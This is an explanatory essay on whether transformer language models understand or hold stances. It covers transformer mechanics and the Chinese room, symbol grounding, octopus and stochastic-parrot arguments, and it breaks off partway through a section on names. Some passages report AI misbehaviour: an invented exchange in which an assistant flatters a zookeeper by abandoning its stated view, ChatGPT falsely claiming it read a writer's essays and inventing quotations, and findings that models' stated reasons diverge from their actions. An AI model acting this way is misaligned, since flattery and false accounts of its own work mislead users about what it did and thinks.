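# Whether transformer language models understand or hold stances: the views of engineers, philosophers and skeptics

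## What a language model is, and what "understand" and "hold a stance" could mean

A language model is an artificial neural network that assigns probabilities to what could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many programs that write code or summarise documents. Their output often reads as if its source understood the subject and held opinions about it. Engineers, philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about whether the models do either. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, sort the disputants into three camps: "anthropomorphisers", who freely apply words like "understanding" to the models, "deflationists", who would allow only statistical or mathematical terms, and "indifferentists", who think the question doesn't matter as long as the output is good. Some of the disagreement is about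 how the models work, but much of it is about words, because "understand" has several established senses and "stance" has at least two.

### From text to a probability

The models in this report are all transformers, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Earlier networks read a text in order and carried everything forward in a single fixed-size vector (a list of numbers). Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that by the end of a novel, such a network had compressed or overwritten much of what it took in from the early chapters. A transformer processes the whole sequence together and keeps a separate vector for every position in it.

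A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or a meaningless fragment. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each number, called the token's embedding, whose values it learned in training. At this stage the vector for "bat" is the same in every text, and it may carry features related to both sport and animals.

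Attention is the operation that fits the vector to its context. For each position i, the model computes a weight for every position up to and including i. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to form a weighted mix:

mix(i) = a(i,1) · v(1) + a(i,2) · v(2) + … + a(i,i) · v(i)

Here v(j) is a vector that the model derives from position j, and a(i,j) is the weight that position i puts on position j. The weight is large when a "query" vector from position i matches a "key" vector from position j. As a made-up example, suppose the text is "At the baseball game the bat" and each vector has two numbers, the first for sport and the second for animals. The vector for "baseball" is (1, 0) and the vector for "bat" is (0.5, 0.5). If the position of "bat" puts a weight of 0.6 on "baseball" and 0.4 on itself, the weighted sum is (0.8, 0.2). The model adds this to the vector it already has for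 "bat", which gives (1.3, 0.7), so the sport number is now larger than the animal number. Real vectors have thousands of entries, few of which have such a clear meaning.

Many attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that heads can specialise, for instance in subject-verb agreement or in what a pronoun refers to, such as the "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". A further small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and this network together form a layer, and a large model has dozens of layers. Each layer takes the running vectors as input and adds its results to them. Queloz and Beckmann compare this to a jury that has no presiding juror but must eventually return a single verdict. The jury works in relays, with a fresh panel arriving each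 morning, reading selectively from the notes on a common table, and leaving its own notes there.

The verdict, in a transformer, is a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

P(next token | all earlier tokens)

The model turns the vector at the last position into one score for each possible next token. It then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose only three tokens could follow "At the baseball game the bat", and the model gives "broke" a score of 4, "flew" a score of 2 and "slept" a score of 1. The powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. The probabilities are therefore 84.4% for "broke", 11.4% for "flew" and 4.2% for "slept".

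The network outputs this distribution, and a separate decoding rule picks one token from it. The rule may always take the most likely token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Operators can also set a "temperature", which divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the same three tokens get 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. After picking a token, the program appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

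Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, emphasizes the difference between the distribution a model has learned and any particular sample from it. The difference matters especially for opinions. If a model assigns 60% probability to "yes" and 40% to "no" on a question of value, some users will see a firm "yes" and others a firm "no", but none will see the split.

### Pretraining and post-training

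A new network has random weights (the adjustable numbers in its connections) and outputs nonsense. It is then pretrained on websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words in total. At each position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the sentence above had continued with "broke", the penalty would have been 0.17, and with "slept" it would have been 3.17. The program then shifts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No one has to annotate the text or explain its meaning, whereas earlier networks usually learned one task, such as translation, from examples that people had labelled by hand. Keller and Eisenmann note how surprising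 it was that next-token training alone, at sufficient scale, yields models that handle a vast range of tasks.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or keep up a conversation. Given a question, it may well output more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers first train it further on examples of prompts with good responses. People then rate or rank its outputs, and another round of training makes the outputs they preferred more likely. Engineers also train many recent models to produce a long stretch of intermediate text, the "reasoning", before the answer.

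Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that the base model has already absorbed the norms and omissions of its corpus. He therefore rejects the picture of post-training as a thin layer of manners over a neutral core. His main case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. The company's own app refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan, or answers with the Chinese Communist Party's position. Filters on the company's servers cause some of this, and the weights cause the rest. Independent groups have retrained the published weights on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and the resulting variants refuse less and reason about as well as before. The same pretrained network can therefore produce quite different political answers, depending on who did the later training.

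Users rarely interact with a language model directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the code around a model that assembles its input, calls outside tools and feeds the results back. The harness can greatly affect what the whole system can do. Lin reports that GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The harness also produces most of what looks like memory. The model's weights stay fixed during use, and a user's earlier messages affect the next reply because the harness puts the conversation so far into the input again. People disagree about whether all this still amounts to "just" predicting the next token.

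### What "understand" can mean

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, recommend putting every question about machine understanding in the form "Does S understand T?" and specifying both S and T. S might be transformers as a class, one trained model, that model with its tools, or the model and its user together. T might be English syntax, a proof or a patient. Specifying S and T removes some confusion, since a claim about one chatbot with a search engine is weak evidence about transformers in general. The word "understand" is still ambiguous, because people use it in at least four ways.

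In its most everyday sense, "understand" applies to sentences. An English speaker understands "the balloon drifts forward", while someone who knows no English does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes this linguistic understanding from the kinds that epistemologists study. Philosophers of language do study it, and Rumfitt (1998), in *Meaning and understanding*, describes an influential school whose members think that questions about meaning are at bottom questions about understanding.

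Understanding why something is so requires more than knowing its cause. A person can know from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides without having any idea how it does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes several accounts of what is missing. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks it is a kind of control over the connection, which shows in the inferences a person can draw from it. Most philosophers add that the explanation has to be true. Someone who thinks an arsonist burned down his house, when faulty wiring caused the fire, does not understand why it burned, even if his explanation is coherent.

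Other philosophers explain understanding in terms of ability. On a view that goes back to Wittgenstein, understanding the word "bottle" means being able to use it properly in varied situations, and this requires no special item in the head. The idea also applies beyond words. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen before and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

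One may object that it also matters how a system produces its answers. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of past measurements. EQUATION computes half of g times the time squared, which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. A scientist who identifies understanding with performance on the test will prefer LOOK-UP. A colleague who cares about what is inside the program will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time, and will regard the test scores as indirect evidence at best. The disagreement narrows if the test includes times missing from the table, where LOOK-UP fails. But the first scientist still thinks that understanding consists in answering this wider range of questions correctly, while the second thinks that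 the correct answers are only evidence of understanding. Much of the argument about language models is similar, with the added difficulty that nobody wrote the program inside the model, so researchers have to find out what it is.

"Understanding" can also mean the experience of comprehension, such as the feeling when a proof or a joke suddenly makes sense. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. Evidence about people gives him some support, since they commonly feel that they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, and then turn out to be badly wrong. Experience seems harder to leave out for some subjects, such as love. In an example that Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what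 love is. The mother means that her daughter lacks the experience, even if she knows the word. Lin grants current models substantial "functional" understanding in bounded domains, by which he means the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the experiential kind. Someone who says that models do not understand may mean only that they lack experiential understanding, and a high test score would not refute that.

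### Stating an opinion, believing a claim, holding a stance

A press officer can state her company's opinion without sharing it. Stating an opinion means producing a sentence in a setting where it counts as putting a view forward. Nobody in the debate denies that language models often output sentences of that form.

Philosophers usually take belief to be a kind of assent, in which a person takes a claim to be true. They class it with wanting and intending as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a claim. A person can hold a belief without ever stating it. Most people who believe that Madrid lies south of Paris have never said so, but the belief would show in how they planned a journey. For language models, Lin would reserve "belief", "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. That is sensible advice, though it leaves open which roles would be enough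 to justify using the terms.

A model's stance is an opinion or evaluation that the model could be said to hold, not just state. For example, the view that zoos should not keep elephants is a stance, while the view that a particular zoo keeps them is a factual belief. Whether a stance is also a kind of belief, or a different attitude such as disapproval, is an old question in ethics. We expect a person who holds a stance to give much the same answer when the question is reworded, to apply the stance to similar cases, and to change her mind for reasons. People meet these expectations unevenly. They also soften what they say out of tact without changing their minds, so a change in wording does not prove a change in stance.

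The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player adopts it when he expects the computer to protect its queen because it "wants" to win. This stance is an attitude the observer takes toward the machine, and it does not imply that the machine has an opinion about anything.

### An invented exchange

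In this invented conversation, a user asks an assistant why a helium balloon in his car drifts forward when he accelerates, although everything else seems to lurch back. The assistant replies, "As the car speeds up, the air inside piles up a little toward the rear, so the pressure behind the balloon is higher than the pressure in front of it. The balloon is lighter than the air it displaces, so that difference pushes it forward, much as buoyancy pushes it up."

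The user thanks the assistant, then asks what it thinks about zoos. The reply reads, "I think most zoos should close. Only a few do enough for conservation to justify keeping wide-ranging animals in small enclosures." The user writes that he is a zookeeper. The next reply reads, "Thank you for telling me. I put that too strongly. Many zoos do valuable work, and people like you make a real difference to the animals. I'd rather say that the weaker ones need to improve."

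There are five competing views of behaviour like this. Skeptics hold that a system trained only on text can learn the form of language without its meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves. Some philosophers of language reply that the words in a model's output can inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text, whether or not the model grasps it. Many engineers treat understanding as a reliable ability and expect well-designed tests to measure it. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. On the role-play account, the model writes lines for a character, such as a helpful assistant, and any opinions in those lines belong to the character.

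## The skeptics' case: fluent text without meaning

The skeptics' main arguments are older than today's chatbots. John Searle and Stevan Harnad published theirs in 1980 and 1990, when AI programs typically followed rules written by people. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the reasoning to networks that learn from text. These authors disagree about what the machine lacks, and therefore about what one would have to add.

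### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues against what he calls "strong AI", the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands. His example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story does not state this.

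Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first, and a third, with rules for handing back certain symbols in response. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. The argument runs as follows:

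1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. In the room, Searle runs the program.
3. He does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument doesn't depend on which program is used, so Searle concludes that no program is sufficient by itself for understanding. A program handles symbols by their shape, and in his words it has "only a syntax but no semantics". He adds the empirical premise that brains produce intentionality (the property of being about something) through their causal powers, so a machine would need equivalent powers to understand. He thinks a man-made machine could understand if it duplicated the relevant causes, perhaps with a different chemistry.

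A transformer is a program in Searle's sense. Given the weights on paper and a very long time, Searle could do the attention sums and the softmax by hand and pass out Chinese tokens. His argument covers any formal program, including one whose rules came from training.

Many AI researchers deny the first premise. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. To the suggestion that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle objects that they are nothing alike. In English, the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem only follows rules about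 which squiggle comes after which. Searle adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since it can also be described as processing information.

The point about memorising is weaker than it looks, because what is true of a process in a man's head may not be true of the man. Someone could run a chess program in his head, step by step, and have no idea why it castled, even though the reason lay in the calculation he had just done. When the man in the room says in English that he can't follow the story, this settles only what he himself understands. Searle needs a further reason to think that nothing else there understands it, and he relies heavily on how implausible it sounds that a man plus bits of paper should understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes functionalism as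 his broader target. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role, so they are unlikely to share Searle's sense of absurdity or find the example persuasive.

The "robot reply" puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to things. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply has already given up the idea that symbol manipulation is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the legs, but he knows nothing about this and understands no more than before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the robot reply with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because the right causal chain joins them.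 On such a theory, Searle's ignorance of the chain may not matter as long as the chain exists.

A newer objection to Searle's room comes from Nonzero's newsletter essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, which argues that language models do have a semantics. Its toy example maps animals by how deadly and how fast they are, with the rattlesnake at (8, 3), the scorpion at (5, 2) and the tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A model's vectors form a similar map with thousands of dimensions, and the model uses it to compute its output, whereas the rules in the room pair one string of shapes with another. This is a fair criticism of the room as a picture of a language model, but Searle could also do the arithmetic on the vectors and still not know which of them stood for the tiger.

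### Symbol grounding

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argues that the relations among words are not enough to learn what they mean. He gives the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. A reader who already knows Chinese can interpret the entries, but then their meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad asks how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself.

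*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as rule-based programs, while Harnad's covers only purely symbolic systems, and that Harnad thinks the grounding problem has a solution. He proposes a hybrid system in which a network first learns to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories. The names of these categories become the system's elementary symbols. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) stresses that the sensory representations are not themselves symbols. The system can then build further meanings by combining the elementary ones. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

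A transformer that learns only from text learns how words relate to each other but has no senses to connect them to the world. Its inputs are token numbers such as 359, which are as arbitrary as Chinese characters are to Searle. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concludes that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded. Harnad's solution still offers engineers some hope, because if most words can get their meaning from combinations of a few grounded ones, a model that has learned many relations between words may need only a modest number of connections to the world.

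Researchers disagree about what would count as solving the symbol grounding problem. The roboticist Luc Steels announced that it "has been solved", while *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls it ill-posed because it assumes that thought consists of manipulating symbols. According to *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015), a physical link between a symbol and a thing does not explain how the symbol can be about the thing. Smoke, for example, has a physical link to fire without being about it. Grounding is also hard to test. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes an attempt to measure it with written prompts, including questions about an invented word, "kluben". A skeptic of Harnad's sort would object that a written answer about an invented word still only relates words to other words.

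### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, bring the grounding problem to language models ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding). They start with definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about, and it concerns something outside language, which may be the physical world or an abstract one such as bank accounts. Meaning is a relation between the two:

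M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M contains every pair (e, i) such that people can use expression e to evoke intent i. For instance, "It's cold in here" forms one pair with the intent to report the temperature and another with the intent to get someone to close the window. On this definition, understanding means working out i from e.

The conventional meaning of an expression stays constant across all its uses. English supplies a relation C ⊆ E × S between expressions and their conventional meanings. A listener recovers the conventional meaning, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to guess what the speaker intends. When a photographer asks her to "do a Napoleon", for example, she has to work out that he wants her to put a hand inside her coat.

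Bender and Koller then imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph over an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

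While A makes small talk, O may well pass as B. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't build the catapult and try it. But he may notice that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and A may accept this as a meaningful reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and Bender and Koller say he would fail the test here if A lived long enough to notice.

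Their argument has three premises: meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, a language model's training data contain only form, and no learner can recover that relation from form alone. They conclude that a language model, which they define as a system trained only to predict strings, cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

This claim is bolder than Searle's in one respect. Searle grants that the room could pass any test, while Bender and Koller expect a system with access only to form to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They tried some prompts on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Its advice about the bear included punching it with a stick and running to the store. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it offered seven, six, ten and five, and once wrote a story without giving a number. Bender and Koller were wrong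 to think this problem was beyond "any pure LM". OpenAI's GPT-3, a larger network that also learned only by predicting text, came out the same year as their paper and could add two-digit numbers almost without error after a few examples.

Current assistants also give sensible advice about bears. A skeptic can reply that their training text is full of such advice, while O had only two people's conversation. But Bender and Koller hold that quantity is irrelevant, and they let O listen for as long as he wants. They allow that a system might score well by memorising a vast number of prompts and responses, though it would need infinitely many to keep up with the new things people want to say. Millière and Buckner compare this picture with "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a giant database. They reject it as a description of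 language models, which memorise some passages but also produce text that is not in their corpus.

The remaining option is to say that good answers do not require meaning. Bender and Koller consider this step for translation. They grant that their conclusion would seem to be in doubt if a system that learned from separate texts in two languages, without any translations, came to translate as well as one that had them. But they add that such a result might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Skeptics may revise their view of what a task requires, but if they do so each time a system succeeds, "a sufficiently sensitive test" no longer refers to any particular test.

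### Does text carry only form?

The first premise is partly a choice about how to define meaning. Philosophers who think that words get their reference from a community of speakers, or that a word's meaning lies in its role among other words, would reject the premise as it stands. Bender and Koller reply that any account that leaves out the link between language and things outside it ignores what people use language for, which is to convey intents.

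Computer code poses a problem for Bender and Koller's second premise. They imagine a model that learns from all the well-formed Java programs on the website GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and must then execute one. They think the model obviously could not do this. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept this but answer that a human developer must equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. That seems unnecessary. If a test specifies that add(3, 5) should return 8, a model that can work out the 8 before it appears will receive a lower penalty in training, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is.

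Bender and Koller allow that a dataset of sentence pairs labelled "entailed" goes beyond form, so a system might learn some aspects of meaning from it. But the label is one more string, and ordinary prose contains similar material, such as questions with answers, sums with results, instructions followed by accounts of what went wrong, and expressions like "so", "therefore" and "no, that's false". This makes the line between bare form and form with some grounding less sharp than their argument requires.

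The third premise is the most interesting. Text is indirect evidence about the world, because what people write depends partly on how things are. Travellers report short journeys between neighbouring cities and long ones between distant cities, so a model with something like a map inside it would predict their reports better than a model without one. Bender and Koller grant that whatever O learned is "a reflection" of the speakers' intents and of the meaning relation, but they call reconstructing the intents from it hopeless. They give good reasons to think that O can't observe the intents directly. However, they don't show that his indirect evidence is too weak, and scientists in other fields learn a great deal about things that nobody can observe.

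A pattern of relations among words may fit more than one set of things, so the octopus O could know all about how A and B use "coconut" and still be unable to pick one out on the beach. He can count the clicks on the cable, which might help him with the number words, and he knows what it is for something to be hard or to float. A model that learns only from text has less to go on, because it has the order and repetition of tokens but no physical surroundings. Nobody knows in general how far a learner can get from so little, and experiments on the insides of actual models are a better guide than intuitions about the octopus thought experiment.

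### What images, tools and feedback change

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from data that connect words with pictures, to the extent that the data represent the speakers' intents. In another of their examples, a model learns from English text and, separately, from a large set of unlabelled photographs. It must then answer how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. They admit that the test is unfair, and they mean it to be, because nothing in the training connected the words with the pictures.

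Developers now routinely connect models to things other than text. Nonzero gives the example of a user who points a phone camera at an apple, asks what it is and then asks which desserts can be made with it. Tools provide another connection. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A coding assistant that runs its program and gets an error message learns something about what its code does when run, which the Java model could not. Even post-training ratings carry some information about whether a reply did what the user wanted, and Bender and Koller list records of successful and unsuccessful dialogues among the possible sources of grounding. Their argument is about systems trained only to predict strings, and few of today's assistants are trained that way.

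Bender and Koller cite studies of children which suggest that seeing pictures alongside words is not enough to learn a language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. Infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not after hearing them on television or radio. Television pairs speech with moving images, so the children apparently also needed interaction, particularly joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. But a system with an enormous number of captioned images may not need the interaction that children do.

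Adding a camera to a language model would not change Searle's mind, since its input would only be more symbols for the person in the Chinese room to manipulate. Skeptics who follow Harnad, or Bender and Koller, cannot dismiss the camera for that reason, because they argued that the missing element was a link to the world.

### Stochastic parrots and their readers

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the skeptical view its best-known label, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). They describe a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. "Haphazardly" is too strong, at least for grammar. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on sentences whose subject and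 verb were adjacent still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. The claim that models work without any reference to meaning is the conclusion of the octopus argument and depends on it.

The other half of the claim is that readers supply the meaning. People who hear English normally hear it from someone who wants to say something, so they look for an intent and usually find one. A does this with O's messages in the octopus story, and Bender and Koller conclude that A "can make sense of them" rather than that the messages themselves make sense. The habit is hard to break. People became attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, even though they knew it was a program. Similarly, the zookeeper who reads that an assistant has changed its mind about zoos is likely to picture a person doing so.

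This explains why fluent text is poor evidence of a mind behind it, but it does not follow that readers supply all of the meaning. A participant in *Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, observes that a text leaves its meaning partly open but limits what one can read into it. For example, no competent reader could take the assistant's explanation of the helium balloon to mean that the balloon drifts backward, or to be about zoos.

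A skeptic may answer that the same is true of shapes made by accident. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, recalls Hilary Putnam's ant, which happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has not drawn Churchill. But its line has no connection to Churchill, whereas the words about the balloon come from a network whose weights depend on what many people wrote about air, pressure and balloons. Krzanowski also argues that a model would write just as fluently after training on grammatical nonsense. That seems right, and it means that fluency alone doesn't guarantee meaning, but it leaves open what a model learns from text that makes sense.

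### The demand for experience

No amount of grounding would satisfy skeptics who mean the experiential kind of understanding, unless the model also consciously grasped what it was writing about. Searle is often read this way. His 1980 article mentions consciousness, contrary to what Nonzero reports, but does not use it as a premise.

Experience can't be all that is missing, because Searle in his room is conscious and still knows no Chinese. Krzanowski makes the same point with a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. Experience is therefore at most one of several requirements for understanding, and even that is disputed. One might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness, as an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out.

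The most serious objection to requiring that a model have experiences is that nobody could ever check whether it does. No accepted test exists, so according to Nonzero the requirement makes the skeptic's position "impervious to counterargument". Nonzero would ask instead whether a model processes information in broadly the way a brain does when a person understands. Searle offers a partial answer to the objection. When critics asked how he knew that other people understand anything, he replied that his question was what we attribute to them, not how we know it is there. By the same reasoning, a claim about a model's experience may be true even if we can't test it. But then skeptics have no better grounds for saying that models lack experience than enthusiasts have for saying that they have it, and the question would remain open.

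### The demand for a body and a stake

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, argued that human understanding depends on bodily skill. A sailor's understanding of "rope" includes how it feels under load and how it behaves when wet, and people never put most of this into words. Dreyfus also thought that people can tell which facts matter in a situation because they have bodies, needs and habits. John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that nobody could understand ordinary stories about shame, loyalty or danger unless things could go well or badly for them.

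Giving a system a camera and a pair of arms would meet only part of this demand. The system would also have to keep itself going in a world that could harm it, and its words would have to be tied to that effort, as they are for a person facing the bear. A language model isn't in this position, because a bad answer may lower its reward in training but doesn't make it go hungry. This demand is easier to check than the demand for experience, since we can examine a system for this kind of self-maintenance.

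It is less clear that understanding requires bodily experience. People with severe paralysis understand ropes, and mathematicians understand objects that nobody can touch or be harmed by. Dreyfus could reply that these people still have bodies and lives, from which their other understanding grew. That is a plausible account of how humans come to understand, but he needs the stronger claim that there is no other way. He also predicted that a program without a body would fail to judge what is relevant in everyday situations, yet language models handle such situations far better than the programs he criticised. Anyone who gives up that prediction but still requires bodily experience needs another reason to care whether a system has it. There may well be such a reason for "shame", as there was for the mother who told her daughter that she did not know what love is, but it is harder to think of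 one for the balloon.

### The demand for answerability

Wilfrid Sellars thought that knowledge belongs to a "logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say. Robert Brandom, who developed this idea, compares someone who reports that a thing is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but the person has committed herself to the thing being coloured and not green, and others may ask her for reasons or hold her to what she said.

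Sambrotta has recently argued in this tradition that language models follow statistical patterns and not norms of inference, as Chacón Sartori (2026) reports in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. Krzanowski, whose account is similar, thinks that a system that understands is committed to what it represents, responds to reasons and can in principle recognise its own mistakes. Its beliefs have to be right or wrong for the system itself, not just for a reader.

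Part of this demand concerns behaviour and can be tested. A system would meet it by keeping track of what it has claimed, drawing the consequences, defending the claim or withdrawing it for a reason, and acting accordingly. The assistant in the zoo conversation did badly, because it gave up its opinion on learning the user's job, which is not a reason to think better of zoos. Chacón Sartori tested whether the reasons models give are related to what they do. He had models choose and explain actions in two engineering tasks, compiler optimisation and tuning the settings used to train a neural network. The models acted successfully 31 percentage points more often than they explained correctly in the task whose causes were mostly hidden, and 30 points less often in the task whose causes were mostly visible. Their explanations were equally coherent in both. These are only two tasks, and the confidence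 interval for the 61-point difference runs from 33 to 91, but the result suggests that a model's stated reasons are often not the ones it acts on.

The demand for answerability also has a social part, since being answerable depends partly on others holding you responsible. Chatbots may fail this part because people don't treat them that way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but nobody proposed holding the chatbot to account, and it is hard to say what that would have involved. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay.

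The best reply to the demand is that its testable part comes in degrees and engineers can work on it. A model might keep a record of its claims from one conversation to the next, check them and retract the bad ones. If it did all this reliably and a skeptic still denied that it was committed to anything, the skeptic would need to say what else commitment involves. Otherwise the charge of untestability would apply here too. Krzanowski does not rule out that commitment could emerge from a sufficiently complex organisation, but he denies that present models have any mechanism for it, mostly because they learn by optimising probabilities. That describes how a model's mechanisms came about, but finding out what they are would require looking inside the model.

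## Whether a model's words can have meaning without a human speaker

A program at a railway station joins recorded words into the announcement that a train will leave from platform 4. Nobody thinks the program understands trains, but the announcement is false if the train leaves from platform 6. Output can therefore have meaning even when the system producing it understands nothing. This middle position is easy to overlook because skeptics such as Bender and Koller tend to deny both that models understand and that their output has meaning, while enthusiasts tend to accept both.

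Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend the middle position. They hold that if a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and gets "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They set aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means anything by it. In their view, meaning is "a low bar", and saying that a text has meaning doesn't imply that the text is good or that its source has a mind.

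Most complaints about chatbots assume that their words have meaning. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. She sent a link, and ChatGPT called the essay "a stunning piece". When she later asked whether it was really reading her work, it answered "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had never written. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays. Anyone who calls its answer false, or its quotations made up, assumes that the words have their normal English meanings. A skeptic can say instead that the program produced strings that readers tend to take for a false claim. Stone and Stojnić find this cumbersome, and they warn that the same reasoning could make the meaning of human speech depend on the interpreter too.

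The station announcement gets its meaning from designers who decided which recordings go with which events. No designer decided that "those pieces", in one of ChatGPT's replies, should refer to Guinzburg's essays. Stone and Stojnić therefore see a puzzle in three claims that cannot all be true:

- What chatbots output has meaning.
- Output has meaning only if its producer has communicative intentions.
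- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots lack intentions because post-training rewards whole texts that raters like, which does not ensure that the system will consistently favour texts that convey one particular proposition. Bender and her colleagues agree that chatbots lack intentions and conclude that their output has no meaning, whereas Stone and Stojnić hold that the output is meaningful because meaning does not require intentions. Several other philosophers have also tried to explain how the output could have meaning without intentions, mostly by starting with names.

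### Names and their histories

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, a view known as externalism. In Kripke's account, someone names a thing, others learn the name from them, and the name passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches people who know almost nothing about the thing.

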